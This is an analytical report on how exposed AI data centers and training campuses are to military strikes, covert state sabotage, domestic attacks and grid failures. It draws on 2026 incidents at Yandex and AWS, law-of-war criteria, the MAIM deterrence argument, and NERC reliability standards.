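News reports often describe a data center as "knocked out", which can mean interruption, damage or destruction. Interruption means the equipment has stopped working, whether or not it was harmed. Damage means it needs repair, and destruction means the owner has to replace it. The cases from 2026 show that a site can suffer any one of these with little of the others.

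| Site or system | Physical damage | Interruption | Permanent loss of data or equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datagroup, Kyiv | Yes | None, according to the company | None reported |
| Utels, Kyiv | Yes | About two hours for most customers | None reported |
| AWS, one UAE zone | Yes | More than six months | All data stored only there |
| Yandex Cloud | Yes, critical for some equipment | About three weeks until key functions returned | 2.84% of customer data |
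| Yandex's supercomputers | Disputed | At least 15 days | None, according to Yandex |

Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, are the closest thing in these attacks to a training campus, because Yandex trains its language models on them. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. All three use Nvidia's A100 chips and date from 2020 and 2021, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026). Chervonenkis was the world's 19th fastest publicly ranked supercomputer in 2021 but had fallen to 101st by June 2026.

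Four specialists told T-invariant in mid-October that they were convinced Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage, and the article concluded that this probably included all three supercomputers. Their case was an inference from the way the buildings worked:

1. The drone strikes started fires.
2. The cooling fans drew smoke from the fires into the server halls.
3. The filters let a harmful amount of soot through.
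4. The soot settled on the supercomputers' circuit boards and caused short circuits or corrosion.

The first step is well supported, since Benson reproduces a photograph of smoke pouring from the Sasovo site. The second is plausible given the cooling design, but only if the fans kept running. If the strike cut power to the halls, or if staff shut the fans down quickly, much less smoke would have come in. The third depends on filters that the specialists hadn't inspected. The fourth also depends on where the machines were relative to the fire and whether they already had the new liquid cooling. Serious damage was a real possibility, but the argument doesn't justify the specialists' confidence.

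On October 26, Yandex said that the attacks had damaged none of its three supercomputers and that it had moved them all. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it was setting them up at new computing sites, where they would continue training language models. A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the machines worked independently of one another and could therefore be housed in different places.

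The company's engineers could examine the machines, which gave it a great advantage over the specialists. But it also had an obvious reason to play down the damage, to reassure investors and to avoid telling Ukraine that the strikes had worked. Three days later it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Its press release was brief, and outsiders couldn't check it.

Yandex's willingness to announce that it had permanently lost cloud data counts slightly in its favor. But customers would have noticed missing data anyway, whereas nobody outside Yandex would notice a few hundred dead chips. The admission also proves that the strikes destroyed some equipment, though that equipment stored customers' files.

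Later news hasn't settled the dispute. On November 14, the technology site TechRadar still described the supercomputers as damaged in the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration*. Yandex's announcements of November 10 and 19 gave figures for customer data. The best evidence would come from the company running a standard benchmark on the machines at their new sites and publishing the results, or letting an independent engineer inspect them.

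It seems more likely than not that most of the chips survived. Yandex made a specific claim that would become embarrassing if the machines never returned to service, while the argument against survival relies on a general mechanism. Both sides may be partly right, since Yandex could have cleaned soot off some boards, replaced a few and then described the supercomputers as undamaged.

Even if the strikes did not damage the supercomputers, Yandex lost more than two weeks of training on its most powerful machines. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company on when the machines would be "brought back online", so they were still out of use on October 26. By then, Galushkin had been down for at least 15 days and the two in Sasovo for at least 18.

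### What carries over to a gigawatt campus

All of these sites were much smaller than the largest training campuses. Udinmwen's headline gives the speed of Yandex's supercomputers as 20 petaflops, or 20,000 trillion calculations per second. An A100 chip has a peak speed of 19.5 trillion in the high-precision arithmetic used for supercomputer rankings, so a 20-petaflop machine needs at least 1,000 of them, and in practice somewhat more. Yandex's three supercomputers together probably have a few thousand chips, compared with about 400,000 newer and much faster ones at Abilene.

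Martin argues that data centers are especially vulnerable because they are large, their locations are fixed and their systems are closely integrated. He notes that data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, while the original plan for the Stargate UAE campus, which Iran has threatened, called for ten square miles.

A bigger site is easier to find and harder to defend, and it gives an attacker more to hit. But a strike that wrecks an average data center, and perhaps the owner's whole investment at that location, would leave most of a campus standing. Abilene has about 4 million square feet in eight buildings, so its average building is five times the size of Martin's average data center. If an attack destroyed one building and did no other damage, the campus would keep seven-eighths of its computing power.

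By Epoch AI's formula, each Abilene building holds about $2.7 billion in servers and network equipment. A campus owner can therefore lose a smaller share of its site than Yandex did at Sasovo and still lose far more money.

Whether damage stays in one building depends largely on how closely the campus's buildings are integrated. The strikes in the Gulf and Russia showed that power and cooling failures can stop servers that the attack did not hit, so on a campus the most serious failures would be in equipment that several buildings share. If one building failed, a synchronized training job would stop in all of them, but the operators could restart it from a checkpoint on the surviving chips as long as those still had power and cooling.

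The warning about soot applies less to Abilene and the Fairwater campuses. Liquid in closed pipes takes most of the heat from their chips, so the halls need far less outdoor air than Yandex's did and would draw in less smoke. A fire inside a hall would still expose the equipment to soot and sprinkler water, and that equipment is worth far more per square foot than Yandex's.

The lesson about backups applies very well to AI training campuses. In both the Gulf and Russia, the customers who permanently lost data were those whose only copies were in the places that the drones hit. An AI company can protect itself quite cheaply by copying its checkpoints to a distant site. A checkpoint commonly takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters, which is about one seven-thousandth of the data that Yandex's cloud customers may have lost. The site has to be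 distant because several zones in one small area can be knocked out together, as the Bahrain region shows.

Repeated strikes are harder to plan for. An attacker can deliberately create a common-cause failure by striking until the spare capacity runs out. Yandex had practiced for the loss of one data center but lost most of three within four days. Bahrain kept running with one damaged zone until a second failed in April. A campus would face the same problem if a second attack came while crews were still repairing the damage from the first, because a spare transformer already in use couldn't replace the next one to fail.

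Yandex's rescue of its supercomputers would be very difficult to copy at this scale. Martin wrote on October 16 that data centers can't move when somebody threatens them, and ten days later Yandex announced that it had moved its machines. It could do so because a few thousand older chips need only modest space and power. At 72 chips to a rack, Abilene's 400,000 would fill more than 5,500 liquid-cooled racks. Trucks could carry them, given enough time, but the owner would also need a site with a spare gigawatt and the right cooling, which AI companies are already struggling to find.

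## Whether campuses far from a war could be attacked

The data centers hit in 2026 all stood in countries that were already under fire. Most of the largest training campuses are in the United States, an ocean away from the fighting, and China's are in China. The argument that these campuses are in danger too has four premises:

1. Somebody can reach the campus.
2. They would gain something by damaging it.
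3. They expect the gain to outweigh any retaliation or punishment.
4. The defenses wouldn't stop them.

All four premises have to be true of the same attacker. Taking them from different attackers can exaggerate the danger, for example by combining China's missiles with a lone extremist's indifference to punishment. How plausible each premise is depends a lot on whether the attacker is a state at war, a state acting in secret, or a small group or individual inside the country.

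### A state at war

Distance protects American campuses from most of the weapons that damaged data centers in 2026. Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the UAE with Shahed 136 drones, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. These drones can cross the Persian Gulf but not the Atlantic. Iran had a motive to strike farther away. Vogt and Kollars report in an article for the Modern War Institute that Iran declared 18 major technology companies legitimate military targets, including Microsoft, which built the Fairwater campuses, and Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene. An attack shortly before the declaration damaged an Oracle data center, but that one was in Dubai, within Iran's range.

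Russia and China could strike a campus in Texas, chiefly with intercontinental ballistic missiles. But these missiles normally carry nuclear warheads, and nobody watching a launch could be sure that the warhead was conventional. Firing one at a data center would therefore risk nuclear war. The United States has more ways to strike China with conventional weapons, because it has long-range bombers, submarines and bases in the region. Chinese campuses are thus probably more exposed to open attack than American ones.

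Small drones launched from inside a country can reach a campus however far it is from the war, and they give defenders very little warning. But each drone carries far less explosive than a missile, and the attacker has to get people and equipment near the site without being caught. This kind of attack suits a secret operation better than open war, though a state at war could try both.

A state at war could gain in several ways from attacking a data center. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that Ukraine runs its battlefield management system, Delta, on a public cloud, and that AWS hosts the US military's Maven Smart System. Disrupting such systems can make strategic sense. Vogt and Kollars add that an attack also punishes an economically important company and signals that more may follow. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting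 Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, argues that Ukraine's strikes on Yandex show that governments will now consider data centers effective and legitimate targets, and he expects attacks even in "conflicts short of war".

The military gain from attacking a campus is much clearer if the campus runs inference than if it only trains models. A half-trained model is of no use to an army, so destroying a campus that only trains models would matter more in a war that lasted years than in one that lasted weeks.

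Fear of retaliation is probably the best protection that American and Chinese campuses have. Vogt and Kollars think that a site inside either country has some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Nuclear weapons don't guarantee that protection, since Ukraine hit data centers deep inside Russia. But Ukraine had already suffered years of bombardment and had less to lose by striking back. Nhamo (2026) reports in *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road* that, after the attack on Sasovo, President Zelensky said Ukraine "always responds in kind" and noted that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers.

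A threat to respond in kind should help deter the United States and China from attacking each other's campuses, because each has many billions of dollars' worth to lose. It does less to deter a country like Iran, which has far less computing at stake, although Iran has lost some. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes a strike on March 11 that hit a data center linked to Bank Sepah in Tehran and disrupted salary payments to parts of Iran's armed forces. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites civil society reports that US and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in the city.

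Air defenses would offer only limited protection. On September 27, Russia's defense ministry said its forces had shot down 43 Ukrainian drones during the day, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Within two weeks, Ukrainian drones had reached all three Yandex sites. An American campus in peacetime has no air defenses comparable to Russia's.

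For Russia or China, then, the argument depends mostly on the third premise. An open attack on an American campus seems very unlikely unless the two sides are already striking each other's territory, in which case the campus would be one target among many.

### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of war can't stop a missile, but it affects what commanders will order and how other countries react. It divides everything into military objectives, which armed forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives the definition that states generally accept, including those that never joined the treaty, such as the United States. An object has to pass both parts of a test to count as a military objective:

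- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Under the law of war, a data center is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a concrete rather than speculative military advantage. The first condition usually depends on the data center's use or its purpose, meaning its expected future use. Just Security considers this condition a fairly low bar. A data center that processes military intelligence meets it, while one that holds only the personnel records of civilian park rangers doesn't. If there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the data center as civilian.

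Even an attack on a military objective has to be proportionate. The expected harm to civilians and their property must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and the attacker has to take feasible precautions to limit that harm.

Iranian state television said Iran struck Amazon's data centers to identify their role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. That purpose can't justify an attack, because the attacker has to establish the site's role beforehand. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard also said the sites supported US military and intelligence networks.

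If that was true of these particular buildings, they were probably military objectives. But Just Security found no public evidence that any country's armed forces used them, and the US military generally requires cloud contractors to keep its data inside the United States or on its own premises. Iran may have had secret intelligence showing otherwise. The strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to be put to one.

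Russia's reasons were more specific. Its defense ministry said the Datagroup site in Kyiv processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, according to *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Two days later the ministry said Omega Telecom and Kyivstar data centers provided Ukrainian troops with high-speed internet. Both statements describe current military use, so if true, they should satisfy the first part of the test. The advantage is less certain, at least for Datagroup, which said its services kept running from backup sites. Nhamo notes that Moscow offered no evidence for its claims about the September strikes.

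According to Sputnik's Chinese edition, the ministry said another site in Kyiv served government and commercial customers, and that its services included some the Ukrainian army needed. The ministry in effect admitted that much of the site's work was civilian.

Zelensky's reason, that Russia had hit similar sites first, is irrelevant to whether Ukraine could lawfully strike Yandex's sites. That depends on what the sites did for Russia's military.

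### Campuses with military and civilian customers

Suppose one building on an eight-building campus analyzes intelligence for the US military while also serving ordinary customers, and the other seven do only commercial work. The mixed building is a military objective despite its civilian customers. The United States and Israel take the view that the whole building counts as military, so an attacker needn't weigh damage to civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must. Under both views, the attacker must weigh harm to civilians in or near the building and damage to civilian property nearby. Lawyers disagree about how to treat the other seven buildings, as they do about civilian buildings on a military base.

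A Just Security article argues that a data center is a lawful target only if it is doing military work at the time or has such work planned, not merely because it once trained a model that an army now uses. A campus that finished training a general-purpose chatbot last year would therefore still be civilian even if soldiers were running that chatbot on computers elsewhere, but it probably wouldn't be if it were retraining the model for use in the war.

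Military contracts are a bigger source of disagreement. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to the US military through the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. According to Just Security, a particular site has to serve the military to be a lawful target, whatever contracts the company holds. But the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy, argues that a contract for military use of a data center's equipment can be enough to show intended future use. It also argues that exceptionally powerful computers might qualify as targets because an army could decide to use them.

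On that broader reading, a training campus might meet the first part of the test before it had done any military work. Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that such sites are targets, and they still require a definite military advantage. But nearly any large AI campus has chips that an army could use, so this reading would greatly weaken the rule that doubtful cases count as civilian. Just Security's narrower reading seems better for that reason, although a commander who wanted to attack a campus would presumably prefer the broader one.

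The second part of the test, whether an attack offers a definite advantage, depends partly on how concentrated the computing is. Alcala and Nasu say that destroying a server may offer no definite advantage if the same data exists elsewhere or other computers can take over. According to Just Security, there would still be an advantage, but a smaller one. An army can copy its data to another city far more easily than it can find another gigawatt of AI chips. If it depended on one huge campus, destroying that campus would clearly offer an advantage. Spreading the work over several sites would weaken the legal case for attacking any one of them.

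A remote training campus may also be easier to attack without violating the proportionality rule than a cloud data center in a city, because it has fewer neighbors and losing it is less likely to shut down a hospital. Inconvenience to customers doesn't count as harm under the rule, and lawyers haven't settled whether a loss of service without physical consequences ever counts.

Governments can reduce this danger by keeping military work away from civilian sites. Just Security gives the example of self-contained modular data centers that Amazon supplies to the US Department of Defense. The separation protects a commercial campus only if the enemy believes it is real.

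### Covert sabotage by a rival state

A state that acts in secret doesn't need a missile. It can send agents, recruit an employee or break into the computers from abroad, so distance offers little protection. The best-known argument that a state would want to do this comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

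1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. A state that built it and lost control would endanger everyone.
3. Rivals therefore face a threat to their survival whether the project goes well or badly, and they won't wait for it to finish.
4. Sabotaging such a project is relatively easy, and protecting it is very hard.
5. A state that understands this will expect rivals to disable its project, so it has reason not to make a bid for dominance.

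"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position. As with nuclear weapons, the threat of an attack is supposed to make the attack unnecessary.

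The paper orders the possible attacks by how far they escalate: espionage, covert sabotage such as quietly degrading a training run, open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, physical strikes on the same targets, and broader hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call physical strikes "likely unnecessary" and want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they can avoid such strikes. The paper is therefore better evidence for a danger of hacking and insider sabotage than of missiles.

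Hendrycks and colleagues respond to the objection that a state could protect its project by building underground. They argue that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction or threaten something else the state values. This reply is fairly strong for a site of a gigawatt or more.

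The paper has a weaker answer to the problem of knowing when to act. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack, which is hard to miss, but action under MAIM depends on a judgment about what a project will become. That judgment is difficult because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. The paper proposes spying, inspections and AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets, though it calls the last of these speculative. It also lists defining escalation thresholds among the problems with no tidy technical solution. A rival could therefore attack a harmless project or act too late to stop a dangerous one.

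A strike on one campus might also set the project back less than the theory requires. If the owner has copied its checkpoints to a distant site, the project loses time and chips but can resume elsewhere. The rival might have to disable many sites to stop it. The paper's escalation ladder puts a large attack on many data centers in its highest category, together with threats to assets unrelated to AI. Spreading a project across many sites would therefore force the attacker to risk a wider war, even if it didn't make any single campus harder to hit.

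The paper's historical examples also suggest that states are readier to sabotage a rival's program covertly than to bomb it, though three cases can't settle much. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both the Soviet Union and China became nuclear powers. But Stuxnet, the covert cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment program, did go ahead.

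A state might also attack a campus just to slow a rival down, even if it did not fear superintelligence. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model two countries that compete for AI power. Each tries to obtain more chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and looks for ways to degrade its rival's supply of them, by force or by other means. Under this model, the delay alone could make an attack worthwhile, without any bid for dominance. The model is a diagram of causes and effects without measured values, so it can show how such a contest might develop but not how likely an attack is.

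Secrecy lowers the risk of retaliation, because a fire or power failure may look like an accident and a government will hesitate to punish another state without good evidence. But secrecy also makes sabotage less effective as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage the other has to be common knowledge. An attack that everyone mistakes for an equipment fault doesn't deter anyone. States could get around this by making their abilities known while denying particular operations.

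Covert sabotage is the most plausible way for a foreign state to damage an American or Chinese campus in peacetime, since the attacker has a motive, can get access and may escape blame. But the same reasoning favors cyberattacks over explosives, because the victim of a bombing knows at once that it was attacked and may not suspect an attack when a training run goes badly.

### Violence over data centers in the United States

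People inside the country can reach a campus most easily, and they have a wide range of motives. WDBO cites the researcher Jordyn Abrams, who says data centers have become a target for extremists with anti-technology, anti-government and environmental views. Vogt and Kollars expect terrorist groups to see data centers as symbols of the West.

The clearest case of violence so far was against a person. Early on a Monday morning in April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council, and left a note with the words "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home but were not hurt. Days earlier, on April 1, a city commission had approved a Metrobloks data center, according to Good Morning America. Police called the shooting isolated and targeted, and the FBI joined the investigation. Police had not identified a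 suspect at the time, CBS News reported.

An attack on officials or their families could affect what gets built if officials become afraid to approve a project or to hold office at all, but it can't interrupt any computing. Fences and guards at the campus don't prevent such an attack, because officials and their families live elsewhere.

In November, a grand jury indicted a 23-year-old man over an explosion and fire on June 21 at a substation of the utility Salt River Project in Mesa, Arizona, according to Corrado's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* (2026). The local news site Focal News reports in *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) that the substation supplies a nearby data center. Prosecutors say the man broke in and set off a homemade bomb. He suffered severe burns and called 911. His trial is tentatively scheduled for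 March 2027.

If the allegations are true, the case shows that one person without a state's resources could get past the fence of a site that supplies a data center. It shouldn't be counted as an attack on AI or data centers unless the motive becomes known, because prosecutors haven't publicly tied the explosion to a dispute over either one, and many people have attacked substations for other reasons.

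The threat of punishment probably deters most people with a grievance. The Mesa defendant faces five felony counts and is in jail on a $1 million bond. But the threat has less effect on somebody who expects to die, wants publicity or hasn't thought far ahead. Small groups are limited mainly by how much harm they can do. The damage in Mesa came to nearly $148,000, while Epoch AI's estimate for the Abilene campus is $31.2 billion. Still, a cheap piece of equipment can cause a long outage if many buildings depend on it and nobody has a spare.

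## Sabotage of substations and transformers

The explosion in Mesa happened at a substation that supplies a data center. An attack of this kind can shut down a campus without damaging it, by cutting off its power. The campus shuts down completely only if no other supply can carry the load, and it stays down for long only if the damaged equipment is hard to replace.

### Why a large transformer is hard to replace

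A dedicated substation serves a single customer. Its transformers lower the voltage. Its protective relays measure current and voltage, and when they detect a fault, such as a short circuit, they open circuit breakers to disconnect the affected line or transformer, usually within a fraction of a second.

A transformer has two sets of windings around a steel core, generally in a tank of oil that insulates and cools them. The ratio of turns between the windings sets the ratio of voltages. For example, a unit that steps 345,000 volts down to 34,500 has ten times as many turns on the high-voltage side. The current rises as the voltage falls, so if the unit carries 200 MW, each of the three input wires carries about 335 amperes and each of the three output wires carries about 3,350.

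Manufacturers build large transformers to order because the design depends on the site. The input and output voltages, power rating and impedance (opposition to alternating current) all have to suit it. If the impedance is too low, a short circuit can draw more current than the breakers can interrupt. If it differs from that of the transformers connected in parallel with it, they won't share the load evenly. A working transformer from another utility may therefore be useless as a replacement.

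Few factories can make the largest transformers, which take a lot of skilled manual work and can weigh hundreds of tons. Buyers have recently had to wait years for delivery, and the data center boom has added to demand. A crew can often replace a damaged cable or breaker much sooner, so the length of an outage depends heavily on whether the transformers survive. The spare already in service at Abilene avoids this wait, at least for the first transformer to fail.

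### Metcalf and Moore County

A rifle attack in 2013 damaged a critical substation in Metcalf, California. It didn't cause a long blackout, because the utility could bring in power by other routes. But the attack changed how American utilities thought about security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018), and led to the country's first mandatory standard for protecting substations.

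A firearms attack in Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022 cut power to about 45,000 Duke Energy customers, Utility Dive reports. Later that month, damage to several substations in Washington State caused more than 14,000 outages.

The number of customers who lose power depends on both the damage and what else can supply them. The network had other paths around Metcalf, but the customers in North Carolina evidently had none that could take over immediately. A campus supplied only by a dedicated substation would be in the same position as those customers, even on a large and reliable grid.

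Customer counts in a utility's outage statistics would also understate how serious such an attack was, because a campus that draws 1,200 MW may appear as one customer.

### Why the grid can pass N-1 when a campus fails it

Grid planners apply the N-1 rule to the whole system, which can keep running after losing any one element even if that loss cuts off power to a customer.

When a line develops a fault, the breakers at its ends open to isolate it, and any customer connected only by that line loses power. Planners distinguish this from non-consequential load loss, which NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) defines as the loss of load that isn't part of removing the faulted equipment. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the US grid, and its planning standard generally rules out non-consequential losses after a single ordinary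 fault. The standard doesn't guarantee each customer a second line, so if the only line to a campus fails, the campus may lose all grid power without any violation of the standard.

The loss of even a very large campus may barely affect a grid. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, was serving almost 100,000 MW on the morning of July 22, 2026. A 1,200 MW campus would have been 1.2% of that load.

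A campus itself meets N-1 if it can still carry its full load after losing any one line, transformer or other part of its supply. Suppose a 1,200 MW campus has two substations that can each carry 600 MW. Losing one would halve its power. To keep everything running after losing a substation, it would need either two substations of 1,200 MW or three of 600 MW, with cables and switchgear that could move the load between them. On-site power that can run without the grid could also fill the gap, but a gas plant the size of Abilene's would be too small.

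Meeting the N-1 rule protects a campus against only one component failure at a time. The rule was a reasonable response to accidents, which usually break one thing, but a saboteur may damage several transformers in one visit.

### What CIP-014 protects

The US physical-security standard that followed Metcalf, CIP-014, concerns substations whose loss would endanger the grid. NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), a draft of the standard's next version, gives its purpose as protecting transmission stations, transmission substations and their main control centers if a physical attack on them could cause any of three things:

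- instability, in which the grid can't keep its voltage or frequency under control
- uncontrolled separation, in which the grid breaks into pieces without anybody having planned it
- cascading, in which one failure sets off others over a wide area.

The owner of a transmission network must first list the substations that meet the standard's size and connection criteria. It then simulates the loss of each one, and an independent party checks the results. If losing a substation could cause one of the three outcomes, the owner must assess the threats to it and carry out a security plan, which a third party also reviews. The owner must repeat the assessment at least every 36 months.

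NERC's physical security standard, CIP-014, will usually not require a campus's substation to be protected. The standard covers transmission owners and operators rather than their customers, so it doesn't apply if the campus owns the substation. PJM noted in August 2026 that data centers were not subject to any NERC reliability standards. If a utility owns the substation, CIP-014 may apply, but it requires protection only if losing the substation could destabilize the wider grid, and cutting off one campus normally wouldn't do that.

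This exclusion makes sense for a standard meant to prevent widespread blackouts, and the owner of a $31 billion campus already has a strong reason to pay for security. But if a utility owns the substation and controls its security, CIP-014 does not correct for the fact that the campus may have far more to lose from an attack than the utility does.

After the North Carolina attack, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, asked NERC to consider whether CIP-014 should cover more substations. NERC reported in April 2023 that it didn't recommend an expansion at that time. Its board adopted a new version, CIP-014-4, in June 2026 and the following month asked FERC to approve it, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026) by Ontario's grid operator, IESO. The new version keeps the same scope but is stricter about how owners do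 their simulations.

One of the changes would address common-cause failure by requiring owners to consider nearby substations together, whoever owns them. The 2025 draft defined nearby as within 1,500 feet (457 meters), measured between fences. A campus owner could usefully apply the same test to its own supply, because two adjacent substations offer much less protection against an attack than two that are miles apart.

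### The July 2024 disconnection in Northern Virginia

A distant fault can also make data centers disconnect themselves, even when their own substations are undamaged. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia. Data centers in the area then dropped about 1,500 MW of load. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centers' own protection systems, not utility equipment, had disconnected all of it.

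Most faults on overhead lines are temporary, so breakers automatically close again to test whether the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent, and the repeated attempts to restore the line caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. The utility's protection system cleared each one correctly, in 42 to 66 milliseconds. During each fault, the voltage in the affected area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

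Data centers switched to batteries during the voltage dips, as designed. Many battery systems return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centers had controls that counted the dips, typically moving the load to backup after three within a minute and keeping it there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and roughly 1,260 MW of load then dropped off the grid for hours.

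A sudden loss of load leaves the grid with too much generation. Frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment or make it disconnect. In this case the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and the voltage peaked at 7% above normal. NERC judged that neither was dangerous, though operators had to act to bring the voltage down.

The risk was more apparent on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia out of service and data centers dropped 2,970 MW of load (the roughly 3,000 MW loss that Henry describes). This raised the voltage, which led data centers to disconnect another 1,099 MW. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, a little less than the two losses combined. The grid still had no significant reliability problems, and PJM brought supply and demand back within its required limits in nine minutes.

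PJM and the data center industry partly disagree about the cause. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data center power systems at AWS, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that in the 2024 event, the utility's reclosing sequence and the data centers' counting controls each worked as intended, but nobody had designed them to work together. He adds that operators copied the same designs from campus to campus, so many sites reacted the same way at once.

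The 2024 evidence supports Savalia's explanation, since about 84% of the lost load dropped at the third dip. His explanation is less convincing for the first wave in 2026, which followed a single line failure. Bernabeu's complaint fits that wave better, although PJM and Dominion, the local utility, had only preliminary findings when he made it.

A fault on a line that a training campus doesn't use can still interrupt its work. Computer power supplies typically hold enough energy for only about 20 milliseconds without input, so the dips of 2024 could have shut down servers that had no battery or other storage. At Fairwater Atlanta, the storage that Microsoft installed to smooth power swings might cover such a short gap, even without a UPS.

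A campus with batteries but few generators can survive a brief dip in grid power. But if its controls then keep it on backup power, it will have to shut down most of its servers when the batteries run out, even though the grid may have been disrupted for only a few milliseconds. For such a campus, returning to the grid quickly is far safer than waiting for somebody to reconnect it.

The second danger is that large campuses could help cause a blackout that shuts them down. PJM already serves around 10,000 MW of large computing loads and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). The drop in July 2026 was equivalent to 38% of the present total. If the same share of 40,000 MW disconnected at once, the grid would lose about 15,000 MW of load, which would be much harder to absorb. This rough extrapolation assumes that new sites would react as the old ones did, which regulators are now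 trying to prevent.

### What NERC requires of large loads

NERC has so far placed most of its demands on grid companies. Its *Essential Action to Industry*, an alert of May 4, 2026, set out seven actions for companies that plan and run the transmission system. Among other things, they should:

- collect data on how each data center's protection and backup systems respond to a fault
- simulate how much load could disconnect at once
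- test new sites with the computers running, if possible at 10% above and below normal voltage
- install fault recorders and set up direct communication with the operators of large sites.

The companies had to report their progress by August 3, but the alert didn't require them to take the actions, and NERC couldn't penalize them for not taking them. This was the second alert on the subject, and responses to the first showed that the companies generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with these loads.

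No longer willing to rely on voluntary timelines, FERC ordered NERC on July 16, six days before the largest disconnection, to file a first set of enforceable standards by the end of 2026. FERC (2026) describes a two-phase plan, with more standards for computing loads to follow. The three new standards that NERC (2026) released for comment cover the studies and data needed to connect a site, communication during operation, and the coordination of protection systems, but not physical security.

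The draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

This first phase does not include a minimum standard for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. Such a standard is the rule that would most directly address the Virginia events, and PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027.

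Some grid operators are already adopting their own ride-through requirements. Those in Texas took effect on August 1, 2026. On November 16, PJM asked FERC to approve requirements for computing loads of 50 MW or more, effective January 16, 2027. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM says these rules would have reduced the effects of the July disconnection if data centers had been following them.

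Savalia accepts that ride-through has drawbacks for data centers. It lets a disturbance reach farther into the building than operators now allow, and some existing equipment would have to be redesigned to do it. But leaving a site's capabilities undocumented also hurts its operator. When a site's settings are in doubt, Texas planners assume that it will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it won't reconnect during the period they simulate. A campus that can show it does better can be modeled more accurately, which should make it easier for the grid to accommodate.

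## Gas supply and winter power shortages

Most new campuses with on-site power run on natural gas. By November 2026, data centers in Texas had permits for about 26,000 MW of on-site gas generation, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026). Campuses that buy all their power from the grid often depend on gas too, because gas is the largest source of electricity in Texas and the PJM region.

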